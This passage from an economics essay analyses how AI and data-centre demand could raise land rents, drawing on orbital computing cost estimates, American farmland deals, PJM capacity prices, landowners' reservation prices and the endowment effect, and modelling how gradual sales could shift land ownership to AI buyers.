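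Other estimates are much less favourable to space. *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes an analysis by Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Turyshev finds that even at a launch price of $100 a kilogram, orbit costs 19 to 29 per cent more than Earth. The two break even only when electricity on the ground costs about 25 cents a kilowatt-hour, over three times the industrial price in Texas. If Texas power costs 8 cents, the ceiling on rent is the 17-cent difference, or about $370,000 a hectare. At the same launch price, Parrack and Moorhouse's estimate would give no positive ceiling.

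Part of the disagreement is over what it takes to build the spacecraft. Turyshev (2026) estimated in an earlier paper, *Orbital Data Centers*, that solar panels, batteries, radiators and the rest would weigh 34 to 59 kilograms for each kilowatt of computing. At 40 kilograms, building and launching the spacecraft would have to cost no more than $250 to $1,000 a kilogram in total to compete with computing on the ground. Launch alone on SpaceX's current Falcon 9 rocket costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that. Parrack and Moorhouse's $100 case assumes that engineers can make the equipment 17 per cent lighter than on Earth and cool it with thin radiators that nobody has yet flown.

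Forecasts of when computing in orbit might match the cost on Earth vary just as widely. Google's *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) suggests that launches could cost $200 a kilogram or less by the mid-2030s. *To Boldly Go*, from the chip industry analysts SemiAnalysis, estimates that computing in space costs more than four times as much as on Earth in 2026 and reaches parity around 2040. The consultancy BCG puts today's cost lower, at 2.5 to 3 times that on Earth, but doubts that orbit will ever compete on cost. TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* reports that Google's head of data-centre energy thinks computing in space could cost up to 100 times more.

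At four times the cost, the ceiling would be around $2.60 per kWh, which is more than customers currently pay for the computing. So orbital computing does not hold down land rents today. It could start to do so in the 2030s, and if Parrack and Moorhouse are right, it could eventually remove most of the reason to put computing on farmland.

The ceiling would not apply to every use AI buyers might have for land. Parrack and Moorhouse expect slow links between satellites to limit orbital computers mainly to running finished AI models, at least at first, so training would stay on the ground. Factories, mines and warehouses also have to be near their materials or customers. If computing moved to orbit, a sunny field in Kentucky would lose value to AI buyers, but a site beside a port might not.

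The number of rocket launches is also limited. Tomaswick reports that supplying one gigawatt of orbital computing with new hardware would take 12,000 tonnes of cargo a year. In Parrack and Moorhouse's slower scenario, launches in 2031 carry about 4 gigawatts of computing into orbit, whereas forecasters expect perhaps 100 gigawatts of new data centres on the ground by 2030. Buyers who could not get a launch would keep bidding for land, so rents could stay above the ceiling for years.

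A temporary rent is worth much less to a buyer than a permanent one. At 5 per cent interest, a rent of $530,000 a hectare each year for ever is worth $10.6 million a hectare. If buyers expected the rent to last only ten years, they would pay about $4.1 million. Owners who expected the same could lease their land for those ten years, collect most of the money and still own the land afterwards.

The sea is a less exotic alternative. *Computing at Sea* (2026) finds that floating and offshore data centres can recover their extra building costs within ten years in places with expensive energy and water, such as Singapore, California, Arizona and Japan. They save on the site and on cooling, but would still need land for solar panels unless the panels floated too. The ocean covers 71 per cent of the planet and most of it belongs to nobody, so floating panels might set a lower ceiling on land rent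 than rockets do.

### Would scarcity slow the making of new AIs?

Expensive land and energy would also discourage firms from making more AI systems. In Korinek's model, with α at 0.3, ten times as many machines on the same land raises total rent only fivefold. Once the income from another machine would not cover its upkeep, rents would stop rising until machines became more productive or cheaper to run.

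This is a good reason to doubt that rents could grow for ever, but it does little to protect people who still own land. The machine population levels off because rents are high, so by then buyers are already making very large offers. High rents also have little effect on growth while hardware is the main expense. In Parrack and Moorhouse's figures, a rent of 24 cents per kWh would raise the cost of computing on Earth by only 28 per cent, which a firm could offset with chips that did 28 per cent more work for the same energy and price. Once chips became cheap and energy made up most of the cost, higher rents would slow growth much more.

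### How long land could stay cheap

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects machines to leave most of the Earth alone. His *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016) describes a future economy of "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. The ems quickly multiply into the trillions and crowd into a few tall, hot cities, while retired humans live elsewhere on investment income. Hanson thinks the ems could easily buy the rest of the planet but would want only energy, raw materials and cooling for their cities from it.

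Such crowding makes sense for minds that run a thousand times faster than ours. To them, a tenth of a second's delay on a long-distance call would feel like nearly two minutes. They would pay a great deal for city land to live or work on, but almost nothing to use a distant meadow that way.

The exception for energy is the weak point. Turyshev's first paper gives projections that American data centres will use up to 66 gigawatts of electricity on average in 2028. At 250 kW a hectare, supplying that would take about 2,650 square kilometres, roughly the area of Luxembourg. Fewer than sixteen doublings of that area would half-cover all the land on Earth. Hanson expects the em economy to double every month or faster. If its use of solar energy doubled at the same pace, the cities would need everyone else's land within a year and a half. If it doubled every two years, that would take just over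 three decades.

Hanson's partial answer is that the forecast covers only the early em era. At em speed, ems could go through a few thousand years' worth of history in a few calendar years, and Hanson doesn't claim to know what follows. Ems might also learn to do more with each kWh, or use reactors and orbital panels. But their lack of interest in meadows would protect the meadows only if one of those alternatives was cheaper than covering them with panels.

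Phil Trammell also expects land to stay cheap for a while, but for a different reason. In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, he and Dwarkesh Patel point out that payments for natural resources make up only about 5 per cent of world income, much less than in the distant past, and show few signs of recovering. The price of a median American house buys over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Trammell and Patel think natural resources' share of income may stay low for a long time, but would presumably rise to 100 per cent as solar panels and robot factories filled the world.

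Korinek's equation cannot produce such a rise, because it fixes land's share at α. For the share to change, the ease of replacing land with other inputs has to differ from what that equation assumes. Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If land starts with 5 per cent of income and all other inputs grow n-fold while land stays fixed, then

land's income ÷ all other income = (5/95) × n^((1−σ)/σ)

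Korinek's equation is the case where σ is 1. Each table entry gives land's share of income, then total land rent as a multiple of its starting level.

| Growth in other inputs | Land easy to replace (σ = 2) | Korinek's equation (σ = 1) | Land hard to replace (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.6%, 3 times | 5%, 9 times | 34%, 48 times |
| 100-fold | 0.5%, 10 times | 5%, 79 times | 84%, 282 times |
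| 1,000-fold | 0.2%, 30 times | 5%, 708 times | 98%, 385 times |

Rent rises in every column, even where land's share of income shrinks. So Trammell and Patel could be right that land will stay a minor part of the economy for a long time, and the offers owners receive could still grow many times over. In the last column, land's share approaches 100 per cent because the economy has almost stopped growing. Output there can never exceed 20 times its starting level, however many machines there are.

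The record so far fits the first two columns better, since machines have multiplied for two centuries without raising the share of income going to natural resources. That may change, because farmers and builders have had many ways to get more out of an acre, whereas better solar panels can raise the example hectare's output at most eightfold. Land might be easy to replace at first but hard to replace as panels near that limit.

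*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, the paper that traced rising rents to what buyers spend on fixed goods, goes further and proves that automation can lower rent. Its author, Song Zichen, models people who divide their wealth among an automated good, a fixed good such as land, and an ordinary good that also serves as money. In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, the total rent of the fixed good is

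pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)

Here p is the rent per unit and S is the number of units. M is the economy's total supply of the ordinary good, q is the price of the automated good and X is the quantity of it people buy. β and γ measure how strongly people want the fixed good and the ordinary good, respectively. Automation changes only qX, the total spending on the automated good, so rent rises exactly when that spending falls.

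Suppose M is 100, β equals γ, and people spend 40 on the automated good, so rent is 60. Automation then cuts the good's price by 90 per cent. If people buy four times as much, they spend 16 and rent rises to 84. If they buy fifteen times as much, they spend 60 and rent falls to 40.

The model is less useful for predicting what AI buyers would pay, because it has no AI buyers. Only consumers want the fixed good, and producing the automated good uses none of it, whereas a real data centre needs a site and energy. Total wealth apart from land is also fixed at M. Even if the automated good became free, rent in the example could not rise above 100, so the model rules out the enormous increases in Korinek's model. If the model included AI owners with their own wealth and the same tastes, M would grow with their fortunes, and rent could keep rising even while people spent more and more on automated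 goods.

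## What data-centre developers pay and how owners answer

No AI system buys land for itself yet. The closest comparison is a data-centre developer, which wants sites and power for similar reasons and has to persuade the same owners. American deals from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how much such buyers will offer and how people respond.

### Prices per acre

American farmland, including buildings, is worth an average of $4,500 an acre in 2026, according to USDA. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, a family sold 173 acres with a fair market value of $590,000 for $10.2 million, according to Space Daily's *A Wisconsin family sold 173 acres at Port Washington* (2026). That is 17 times the fair market value and about $59,000 an acre, close to the top offer in Mason County.

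Prices are much higher beside large power plants. Salem Township, Pennsylvania, has a nuclear plant, a gas plant and heavy transmission lines. Bisnow's *Salem Township Approves 4,500-Acre Data Center District* (2026) reports that QTS, a data-centre company owned by the investment firm Blackstone, paid $586 million for land there. The land covers about 1,700 acres, which works out to roughly $345,000 an acre.

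Land costs even more in Northern Virginia, which has a dense cluster of data centres. GlobeSt (2026) describes the sale of 84 acres of Loudoun County farmland for $100 million. Northern Virginia Magazine reported that Amazon paid $700 million for about 70 per cent of a 270-acre site in Bristow. FOX 5 DC's *Virginia farm worth $2M listed at $50M* mentions that nearly 100 acres in Loudoun sold for more than $600 million. CRE Daily's *Data Centers Land Fetches Record Price in Fairfax County* reports that the investment firm Starwood Capital agreed to pay $166.8 million for 42 acres there.

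| Site | Acres | Price per acre | Multiple of average US farm value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 173 | $59,000 | 13 |
| Salem Township, Pennsylvania | 1,700 | $345,000 | 77 |
| Loudoun County, Virginia (farmland) | 84 | $1.2 million | 265 |
| Bristow, Virginia | about 190 | $3.7 million | 820 |
| Fairfax County, Virginia | 42 | $4.0 million | 880 |
| Loudoun County, Virginia (second site) | nearly 100 | over $6 million | over 1,300 |

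The last column overstates how much data centres raised the Virginia prices. Jonathan Hipp, a broker on the $100 million sale, estimated that the land sold for roughly ten times its value as farmland. That implies a farmland value of about $120,000 an acre, which is more than growing any crop could justify. Farmland so close to Washington must already have been priced partly for its potential use for houses or offices.

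Even so, land is a small part of a data centre's cost. If the Salem site held only one gigawatt of computing, its land would add about 1.6 per cent to Parrack and Moorhouse's five-year cost of $37.6 billion. A developer could pay several times as much for a site that came with power a year sooner. The price stays down mostly because the developer might find another suitable site.

Home builders can't match what data-centre developers pay for land. *Big Tech Is Buying Up America’s Land* reports that northern Virginia is short of more than 75,000 homes, and that a developer near Chicago bought a 55-home subdivision for nearly $1 million a house and demolished the homes. Hipp expects data-centre bids to raise the price of all land in the area, which would benefit people who already own some and hurt anyone hoping to buy a first home.

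### The share of all land

These prices apply to very little land. Moneywise cites an estimate by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield that the average data-centre land deal has grown 144 per cent since 2022, to 224 acres. A thousand deals of that size would take about one in 4,000 of America's roughly 880 million acres of farmland.

The Texas Tribune (2026) expects three data-centre projects in Texas, which has some of the largest, to use at least 16,000 acres in total. The state lost over a hundred times as much agricultural land, more than 1.8 million acres, to other uses between 2017 and 2022. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, objects that developers are choosing the most fertile ground and that nobody will ever farm it again.

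Data centres would need more land if they ran on their own solar panels. But an area the size of Luxembourg could hold enough panels to power all of America's data centres in 2028, and that is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the country's farmland. So a high price for land beside a substation is poor evidence of what a ranch fifty miles from one is worth.

### Electricity prices

Demand for power affects many more people, because a whole region shares a grid. PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. It holds capacity auctions, in which power plant owners promise that their plants will be available in a future year. PJM pays them a daily price for each megawatt (MW) they promise, on top of what they earn by selling electricity, and customers eventually cover the cost.

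The price was $28.92 for the year beginning in June 2024, $333.44 for the year beginning in June 2027 (Southern Maryland Chronicle, 2025), and $325 for the year after that (Utility Dive). For a customer who uses power at a constant rate, that is an increase from about 0.1 to 1.4 cents per kWh.

The price fell slightly at the end because both auctions finished at a federally approved cap, and the cap had come down. The drop doesn't mean that the shortage had eased. In the later auction, PJM fell 6,831 MW short of what it needs for reliability (PJM, 2026), and without the cap the price would presumably have risen further.

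Data centres cause most of the growth in electricity demand. When PJM (2025) raised its forecast of peak demand by about 5,250 MW from one auction to the next, they accounted for nearly 5,100 MW of the increase. BTW Media reports that Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, estimates that data centres account for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July 2026 auction, or 38 per cent, and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion from the last four auctions. Energy Central's *Data centers ‘primary reason’ for high PJM capacity prices* reports that the monitor found data centres had raised the total for the July 2025 auction by 82 per cent.

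Only about 525 MW of the 138,318 MW of capacity that PJM secured in July 2026 was new, so nearly all the money will go to owners of existing capacity. For now, they benefit from scarcity much as landowners do. But high prices should encourage companies to build power plants, and the owners' gain should shrink once enough new plants open.

Household bills have risen far less than the auction price, because capacity is only one part of a bill. Energy Central reported that PJM expected the July 2025 auction to add 1.5 to 5 per cent to some customers' bills. The monitor's $6.3 billion works out at $94 a year for each person PJM serves, but businesses, including data centres, will pay a good part of that. Power Magazine adds that the $16.4 billion is not the full cost to customers, since the auction price doesn't apply to power that utilities supply themselves or buy under separate contracts.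 The monitor also warned that the auctions rely on forecasts of data-centre growth that could be badly wrong. If they are too high, customers will have paid for capacity to serve data centres that were never built.

New demand can lower bills where the grid has spare capacity. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on power lines and sells 1 billion kWh, so it charges 10 cents per kWh to cover the lines. A data centre then buys another 250 million kWh a year. If serving it requires $10 million a year of new lines, the charge falls to 8.8 cents for everyone. If it requires $40 million, the charge rises to 11.2 cents. The effect of PJM's shortage on bills is therefore a poor guide to what happens in regions with idle plants and lines.

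Monitoring Analytics wants new data centres to bring their own generation or get it through separate 15-year contracts. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, issued an order in August 2026 that requires operators to pay for their own power. Such rules protect other customers but could increase demand for land. Supplying one gigawatt from solar panels at 250 kW a hectare would take about 9,900 acres, nearly six times the area QTS bought in Salem Township.

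### Owners who refused

Ida Huddleston and Delsia Bare, the Kentucky mother and daughter who turned down $26 million, had been offered about ten and eight times the local price of farmland, respectively. "My entire life is nothing but the land," Huddleston told the developers, according to GlobeSt (2026). Bare said earlier generations had raised wheat during the Great Depression, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kentucky family snubs $26 million offer to convert their farmland*. They also distrusted the unnamed buyer. In LEX 18's *Mason County mother, daughter reject millions as data center land dispute continues*, Bare guessed it would create no more than 50 of the 400 permanent jobs a county official had promised.

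Their neighbours Andy and Timothy Grosser, who raise cattle, also refused. LEX 18's *Mason County family offered almost $8M for farm* reports that they were offered $35,000 an acre, about six times the farm price, and that the developer's agents wanted an answer within five days. Andy Grosser said the farm meant everything to his father. Farm Policy News' *Farmers Increasingly Rejecting Data Center Bids for Land* (2026) reports an offer of $10 million for 250 acres, or $40,000 an acre, so the developer may have raised its bid.

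In Pennsylvania, 86-year-old Mervin Raudabaugh refused $15.7 million for 261 acres near Harrisburg. The offer of $60,000 an acre was about 13 times the national average for farmland, though land near a state capital probably costs more than average. As Ma reported, Raudabaugh said the decision "wasn’t so much the economic end of it" and that he didn't want to see his two farms destroyed. He sold the development rights to a land trust for just under $2 million and kept the farms.

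None of these owners complained that the price was too low. GlobeSt reports that some developers invited farmers to name their own price, and the farmers still refused. A higher bid might have changed some minds, but these owners were weighing the money against things the developer couldn't offer them elsewhere.

### Owners who sold or wanted to

Marilee and David Kiliti, who had a farm in Salem Township, invited the developers in and sliced up some deer bologna (Parker 2026, *The Americans Striking It Rich in the Data-Center Buildout*). The financial details come from a less reliable retelling by Wang, in *The Real Reason Tech Giants Are Paying Millions For Pennsylvania Hog Farms*. According to Wang, the couple had borrowed heavily to build a large hog barn, neighbours had blocked it, and both were doing other work to get by. They sold 89 acres for over $22 million, or about $250,000 an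 acre, which was 55 times the national farm average, and paid off all their debts.

Debt seems to have put some pressure on the Kilitis to sell, but they received far more than they needed to repay it, and they might well have accepted $22 million even if they had owed nothing.

Blake Hurst, who farms in Atchison County, Missouri, and led the state's farm bureau from 2010 to 2020, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal*, "Developers, make me an offer." He was inviting bids, so there is no price to compare with farm value. Tom's Hardware's *Ex-farm bureau chief invites AI data center developers to buy his land* sets out his reasons, which are mostly about the region. Neighbouring Nodaway County has lost about 13 per cent of its people since 2010. A data centre proposed there would bring 130 jobs and more than $1 billion in tax over 35 years, or about $1,400 a year for each resident.

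Other willing sellers talk about the community too. Rick and Ryan Van Gilder, who want to sell part of a farm in Howell Township, Michigan, told WHMI in *Van Gilder Family Says Proposed Data Center Is About Stewardship* that they had several offers and chose the company they thought would do the most good locally. In Fauquier County, Virginia, critics accused a farmer named Culbertson of putting profit before the county's future. Culbertson replied, in CRE Daily's *Data Center Deal Reshapes Farming Legacy In Fauquier*, that the deal sets aside 50 acres for public use and pays millions towards conservation. These reasons may be sincere, but a seller facing angry neighbours would want to give them anyway, so they are much weaker evidence of what someone cares about than turning down $15.7 million.

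### Neighbours who sold as a group

A data-centre campus needs a large unbroken site, so a 14-acre plot that is worth little to a developer by itself may be worth a great deal as the last piece of a block. Developers who approach owners one at a time can buy the early plots cheaply, but a later owner may then hold out for a very high price. In Salem Township, 96 owners avoided both low prices for early sellers and holdouts by selling together.

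Go Lackawanna's *96 Salem Twp. landowners complete historic 1,700-acre sale* describes how a local firm, 4-3 Consulting, organised the landowners, took the plan through the township's approvals and found the buyer. One seller, Doyle Watts, owned 23 acres that his parents had bought in the 1970s, where he had helped his father build the family house. The money let him retire early, and he thinks that selling as a group got everyone a better price. Most of this account comes from the organiser and two happy sellers. Columbia Scanner's *Massive data center buyouts leave some homeowners worried about the future* (2026) reports that some people living near the site received no offer. It also gives the total sale price as about $540 million, somewhat below Bisnow's figure.

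The first sale encouraged other owners to offer their land. According to Bisnow, another 194 families now want $1.4 billion for theirs, and in October the township nearly tripled its data-centre district to almost 5,000 acres to make room. Supporters in matching shirts filled the meeting. Their organisers have proposed $43 million in community benefits, including $12 million towards a small hospital for an area whose hospital closed in 2022.

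A developer offered the owners of about 150 homes in suburban Ashburn, Virginia, $4.4 million an acre for their whole 130-acre neighbourhood, according to Northern Virginia Magazine's *Data Center Developer Offers Ashburn Homeowners $4.4 Million Per Acre*. The offer averages $3.8 million a home.

Owners find it harder to refuse when their neighbours are selling as a group. The Mason County developer could go round Huddleston's farm, but an owner who wants to stay in the middle of a group's block might cost every neighbour a very large sum.

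### How many owners accept

The share of owners who accept offers is hard to measure because county records show who sold land, but nobody has to register a refused offer. The closest thing to a count comes from Mason County. Gioino reports that the request to rezone the site the company assembled there covers nearly 28 parcels and more than 2,000 acres. Huddleston, Bare and the Grossers, who refused to sell, together own roughly 770 acres. Other owners may have refused without telling a reporter, but on these figures willing sellers account for more than twice as much land as the known refusers.

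News coverage makes refusals seem more common than they are, because a farmer who rejects a fortune makes a better story than one who takes it. Suppose 1,000 owners receive offers and only 50 refuse. If reporters cover half the refusals and one sale in a hundred, readers will see 25 refusals and about 10 sales. Many sales are also deliberately kept quiet. WPXI's *They sell land for data centers. Neighbors have no idea* (2026) reports that neighbours in Derry, Pennsylvania, had no idea a turkey farm was for sale, let alone as a possible data-centre site.

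All these buyers are companies that people own, so the land stays under human ownership. When QTS buys a farm, for example, the land passes to Blackstone and its investors. The Mason County company had still not identified itself in public when other owners agreed to sell, so unless it told them privately, they didn't much mind who was buying. Some owners might still refuse an AI buyer on principle.

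### Moratoria

Local governments can often stop a buyer from building, though neighbours can't veto the sale itself. By August 2026, more than 500 American jurisdictions had restricted data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. In Emerson College polls, opposition to having one nearby rose from 42 per cent in December 2025 to 63 per cent in July 2026.

Nodaway County, whose decline Hurst described, halted its $6.3 billion project in July 2026 for up to six months. A petition against the project had gathered more than 7,000 signatures in a county of about 20,300 people. The commissioners are using the pause to negotiate with the developer, so the county may get a better deal rather than refuse the project.

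A moratorium restricts what a buyer can do with land, while Korinek and Stiglitz's human reservation would restrict who can own it. An AI-run firm could still buy a Nodaway farm during a moratorium and wait for the rule to lapse. It would pay a lower price, which hurts owners like Hurst who would be glad to sell. Hurst also argues that a blocked project goes somewhere else. If so, each new moratorium raises land values in places like Salem Township that welcome developers, and gives owners there more reason to sell.

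Local opposition doesn't always succeed, either. In Saline Township, Michigan, residents voted down a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle, but construction began a few weeks later. Local governments also sell their own land. Fairfax County will spend the proceeds of the Starwood deal on new police training facilities, and a data-centre developer paid a Texas city $10 million for land that a farmer had donated for a park (Tyson, 2026, *Farmer donates land for a park, city sells it*).

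## When an owner sells and how sales add up

A landowner's reservation price is the lowest offer they would accept. It equals the value of using the land, whether by living on it, farming it or renting it out, plus the value of waiting for something better.

### The lowest acceptable offer

Suppose a plot will rent for $10,000 next year, the rent grows by 3 per cent a year, and buyers can earn 6 per cent on their money elsewhere. They will pay 10,000/(0.06 − 0.03), or about $333,000. An owner who discounts the future at 8 per cent a year values the same rents at 10,000/(0.08 − 0.03), or $200,000, and will sell. A more patient owner, who discounts at 5 per cent, values them at $500,000 and will refuse.

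Owners who live on their land may also value it in ways no tenant would pay for. Suppose the impatient owner would give up $7,000 a year, rising in step with rent, to stay on that plot. The land is then worth $17,000/0.05, or $340,000, to them, which is just enough for them to refuse the offer. So attachment can offset impatience, but in this case it has to be worth at least two-thirds of the market rent.

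The value of waiting is harder to calculate. Titman (1985), in *Urban Land Prices Under Uncertainty*, tried to explain why owners leave some very expensive lots in Los Angeles empty. In his example, a lot can hold six flats that cost $80,000 each to build, or nine that cost $90,000 each. Flats sell for $100,000 today, so the owner does better to build six, for a profit of $120,000. Next year they will sell for either $120,000 or $90,000. An owner who waits can build nine if the price rises and make $270,000, or six if it falls and make $60,000. With interest at 12 per cent, and using the flats' current price and rent to value the two outcomes, Titman finds that the lot is worth $141,071 if it stays empty.

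More uncertainty makes waiting more valuable. If next year's price were either $128,000 or $83,000, with today's price and rent the same as before, the empty lot would be worth about $151,000 by Titman's method. The owner would build nine flats at the higher price and only six at the lower one, so they gain more from the higher price than they lose from the lower one.

The value of waiting is a reason to delay building, but not in itself a reason to refuse a sale, because a buyer can wait too. In Titman's example, investors bid the price of the lot up to $141,071, which includes that value. Waiting gives the owner a reason to refuse only if the offer leaves that value out. This could happen if a developer in a hurry pays only for what the site can earn today, or if the owner expects more from the future than buyers do.

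In ordinary land markets, the value of waiting seems to be small. Quigg (1993), in *Empirical Testing of Real Option-Pricing Models*, found that it added an average of 6 per cent to market prices. AI probably makes the future use of land more uncertain than it was in Quigg's sample, so the premium could be larger now. But it would have to be far larger to explain why anyone turned down ten times the farm price.

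### How higher prices change the decision

The higher the price of land, the more money an owner gives up by not selling. A farmer who keeps 100 acres gives up $600,000 at $6,000 an acre and $6 million at $60,000 an acre. But a higher price also makes the farmer richer, and richer people can afford to keep more of what they like.

To see how the two effects combine, suppose a family owns 100 acres and earns $50,000 a year from work. It always spends a fifth of its total income, including the rent that all 100 acres could earn, on land for its own use, and it rents out the remaining acres.

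| Rent per acre | Family's total income | Acres it keeps for itself |
|---|---|---|
| $160 | $66,000 | 83 |
| $1,600 | $210,000 | 26 |
| $16,000 | $1.65 million | 21 |

After the first tenfold rise in rent, the family gives up most of its space. The second has little effect, because by then nearly all the family's income comes from the land and rises with the rent. The family keeps at least 20 acres however high rents go. If it came to care more about space as it grew richer, and spent half its income on land at the highest rent, it would go back up to 52 acres.

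The family gets richer only because it rents out some of its land. A farmer who turns down every offer and keeps farming has the same income as before, however much the land would sell for. Selling part of the farm would help, and the higher the price, the less land the owner has to sell. Someone who needs $600,000 to retire has to sell 100 acres at $6,000 an acre, but only ten at $60,000. A developer who will buy only the whole farm rules this out. An owner who refuses such an offer gives up the price of the entire farm, without the money from a partial sale that would make it easier to refuse.

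### Leasing instead of selling

Leasing also lets an owner earn income from a higher land price while keeping the land. If the plot that rents for $10,000 goes to a tenant for 30 years, with rent rising by 3 per cent a year, the payments are worth about $192,000 today, or 58 per cent of the sale price. When the lease ends, the family gets back the plot, which should then be worth about $809,000. If rents have grown faster than expected, the family can charge the next tenant more.

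So leasing suits an owner who is unsure what AI will do to land values and is about as patient as the buyer. It doesn't suit someone who wants to keep living on the land, since the tenant will be using it.

A longer lease is closer to a sale. On the same assumptions, the payments from a 99-year lease are worth 94 per cent of the sale price. If the tenant paid for all 99 years in advance, the family could spend nearly the full value of the land, and its great-grandchildren would wait decades to get the plot back.

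Companies that put up expensive buildings have good reason to insist on such long terms. If a tenant built a billion-dollar data centre on land with a 30-year lease, the landlord could demand almost anything to renew it in year 29. Solar panels are easier to remove and wear out after a few decades, so their owners should be more willing to accept a short lease. If AI buyers mainly wanted energy, many families could lease out their fields and keep ownership.

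### Why owners ask for more than they would pay

People often want much more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it, a pattern economists call the endowment effect. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, tested it on a class of 44 Cornell students. They gave half the students coffee mugs, which cost $6 at the university bookstore, and let the owners sell to the other half. Since mugs went to every other seat, the owners should have liked mugs no more than the buyers did, and about 11 of the 22 mugs should have sold. No more than four sold in any of the four rounds. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75.

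The students had first traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for a fixed amount of cash. Those trades went almost exactly as standard theory predicts, so the students probably understood the rules.

Kahneman and colleagues ran another experiment to rule out the possibility that owners asked for more because the free mug had made them slightly richer. They added a third group, the choosers, who said at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the cash. Like owners, choosers would go home with either a mug or money. Owners wanted $7.12, choosers valued the mug at $3.12, and buyers would pay $2.87. Most of the gap between owners and buyers therefore came from owners' reluctance to give up a mug, rather than buyers' reluctance to spend money on one.

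When researchers later pooled the published studies, selling prices averaged about 3.3 times buying prices. The ratio was over six for environmental goods. It was lower for ordinary goods and for people who had experience valuing the good in a real market.

Economists disagree about what causes the gap. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler trained their subjects thoroughly in the pricing procedure and found no significant gap for mugs. Plott and Zeiler (2011), in *The Willingness to Pay*, argue that experimenters can make the gap appear or disappear by changing how well they guard against misunderstandings. But when Fehr (2015), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap*, tried to replicate their result, the gap for mugs remained, even among subjects who had made no clearly bad choices in the paid practice rounds.

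Loss aversion, the usual explanation for why people ask more to sell something than they would pay to buy it, also has problems. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2017), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated*, surveyed 3,000 American adults with real money at stake. The size of the gap between a person's buying and selling prices was unrelated to how averse to losses they were. What someone would pay for a lottery ticket also barely predicted what they would sell it for, so a farmer's low bid for a neighbour's field may be a poor guide to what they would want for their own.

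Some landowners probably won't show the endowment effect. Kahneman and colleagues don't expect it for goods that people hold in order to resell or could easily replace for less. An investment fund with 10,000 acres, for example, presumably wouldn't demand more for its land than it would pay for the same land. But *Endowment Effect and Housing Decisions*, by Bao and Gong, found the effect in a field experiment on housing in Beijing.

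The best evidence suggests that farmland owners want a fairly small premium to sell. In a 1997 survey, about 600 farm owners in Illinois, Michigan and Nebraska gave the lowest price they would take for an ordinary field. *Attachment Value and Farmland Prices* (Damon, 2001) found that they wanted 6.1 per cent more than the assessed value from a stranger, and 25.6 per cent more from an unfriendly neighbour. *Explaining Farmland Exchange Anomalies by Including Relational Goods* (Robison and Oliver, 2016) reports that owners would give friends and family a discount of 6 or 7 per cent on the stranger's price. Up to 70 per cent of actual sales went to family and friendly neighbours, and less than 2 per cent to unfriendly ones.

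The survey asked about an imaginary field with no house on it, some distance from the owner's home, so owners would probably want much more for the family farm. But most farmland isn't next to the farmhouse. If owners disliked an AI-run firm as much as they dislike a bad neighbour, these figures imply that it would have to pay about 18 per cent more than another stranger would, which is a small premium for a buyer able to offer several times the farm price.

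### What the seller does with the money

Selling land need not make anyone poorer. The owner of the plot that earns $10,000 a year in rent gets about $333,000 for it and can earn 6 per cent on that, or $20,000 a year. Their wealth afterwards depends on how much of that return they spend.

If the seller and their heirs spend only 3 per cent of the fund each year, the other half of the return stays invested and the fund grows by 3 per cent a year. They spend $10,000 in the first year, which equals the rent on an equal plot, and their spending then rises as fast as rent, so they can keep renting such a plot indefinitely. If they spend all the interest instead, their income stays at $20,000 a year while rent keeps growing, and rent exceeds it after about 23 years.

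| Yearly spending | Share of an equal plot it could rent after 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of the fund, starting at $10,000 | 100% | 100% |
| All the interest, $20,000 | 46% | 10% |
| $30,000, partly from the fund itself | Nothing (the fund runs out in year 19) | Nothing |

The careful seller only breaks even, because rent on the plot uses up everything they allow themselves to spend. They also swap secure ownership for a tenancy that a landlord could end. A sale makes them better off if they are happy to live somewhere cheaper, or if their investments do better than the land.

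If rents grew by 4 per cent a year instead of the 3 per cent buyers had expected, the careful seller could rent only 62 per cent of an equal plot after 50 years. One protection is to put the money into shares of companies that own land, including the buyer if its shares are for sale. The family would then still receive part of the plot's rising rent.

For many households, shares may be a better asset than a home. Trammell and Patel point out that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, mostly in their own homes. They think a cheap house is close to the worst asset to hold as the economy automates, because it doesn't help produce computers, robots or energy. Its price comes mainly from the building and its nearness to other people, both of which they expect to matter less. A family that sold such a house to an AI buyer at a good price and bought shares could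 own more of the economy than before.

### From one sale to many

Suppose people sell 1 per cent of their remaining land to AI buyers each year and never buy any back. After t years they own 0.99^t of what they started with. That leaves 37 per cent after 100 years and 5 per cent after 300.

At a rate of 1 per cent a year, people sell about a quarter of the land they still own every 30 years, or roughly once a generation. They would eventually lose nearly all of it, even if each generation kept three-quarters of the land it started with.

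Buying land back changes the outcome a great deal. Let a be the share of human land that people sell each year, and b the share of AI-owned land that they buy back. The human share stops changing when sales equal purchases. If people own a share H, that happens when aH = b(1 − H), so

H = b/(a + b)

With a at 1 per cent and b at a quarter of 1 per cent, people's share of the land falls to 43 per cent after 100 years and 22 per cent after 300, and eventually settles at 20 per cent. If b is also 1 per cent, they end up with half. The final share depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so halving both would slow the process without changing that share.

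The endowment effect lowers *a* but won't raise *b*. Once a family has sold, its members are ordinary buyers and, like the students without mugs, would offer less than owners ask. Rising rents also make it harder for people who have spent the sale money to buy back in.

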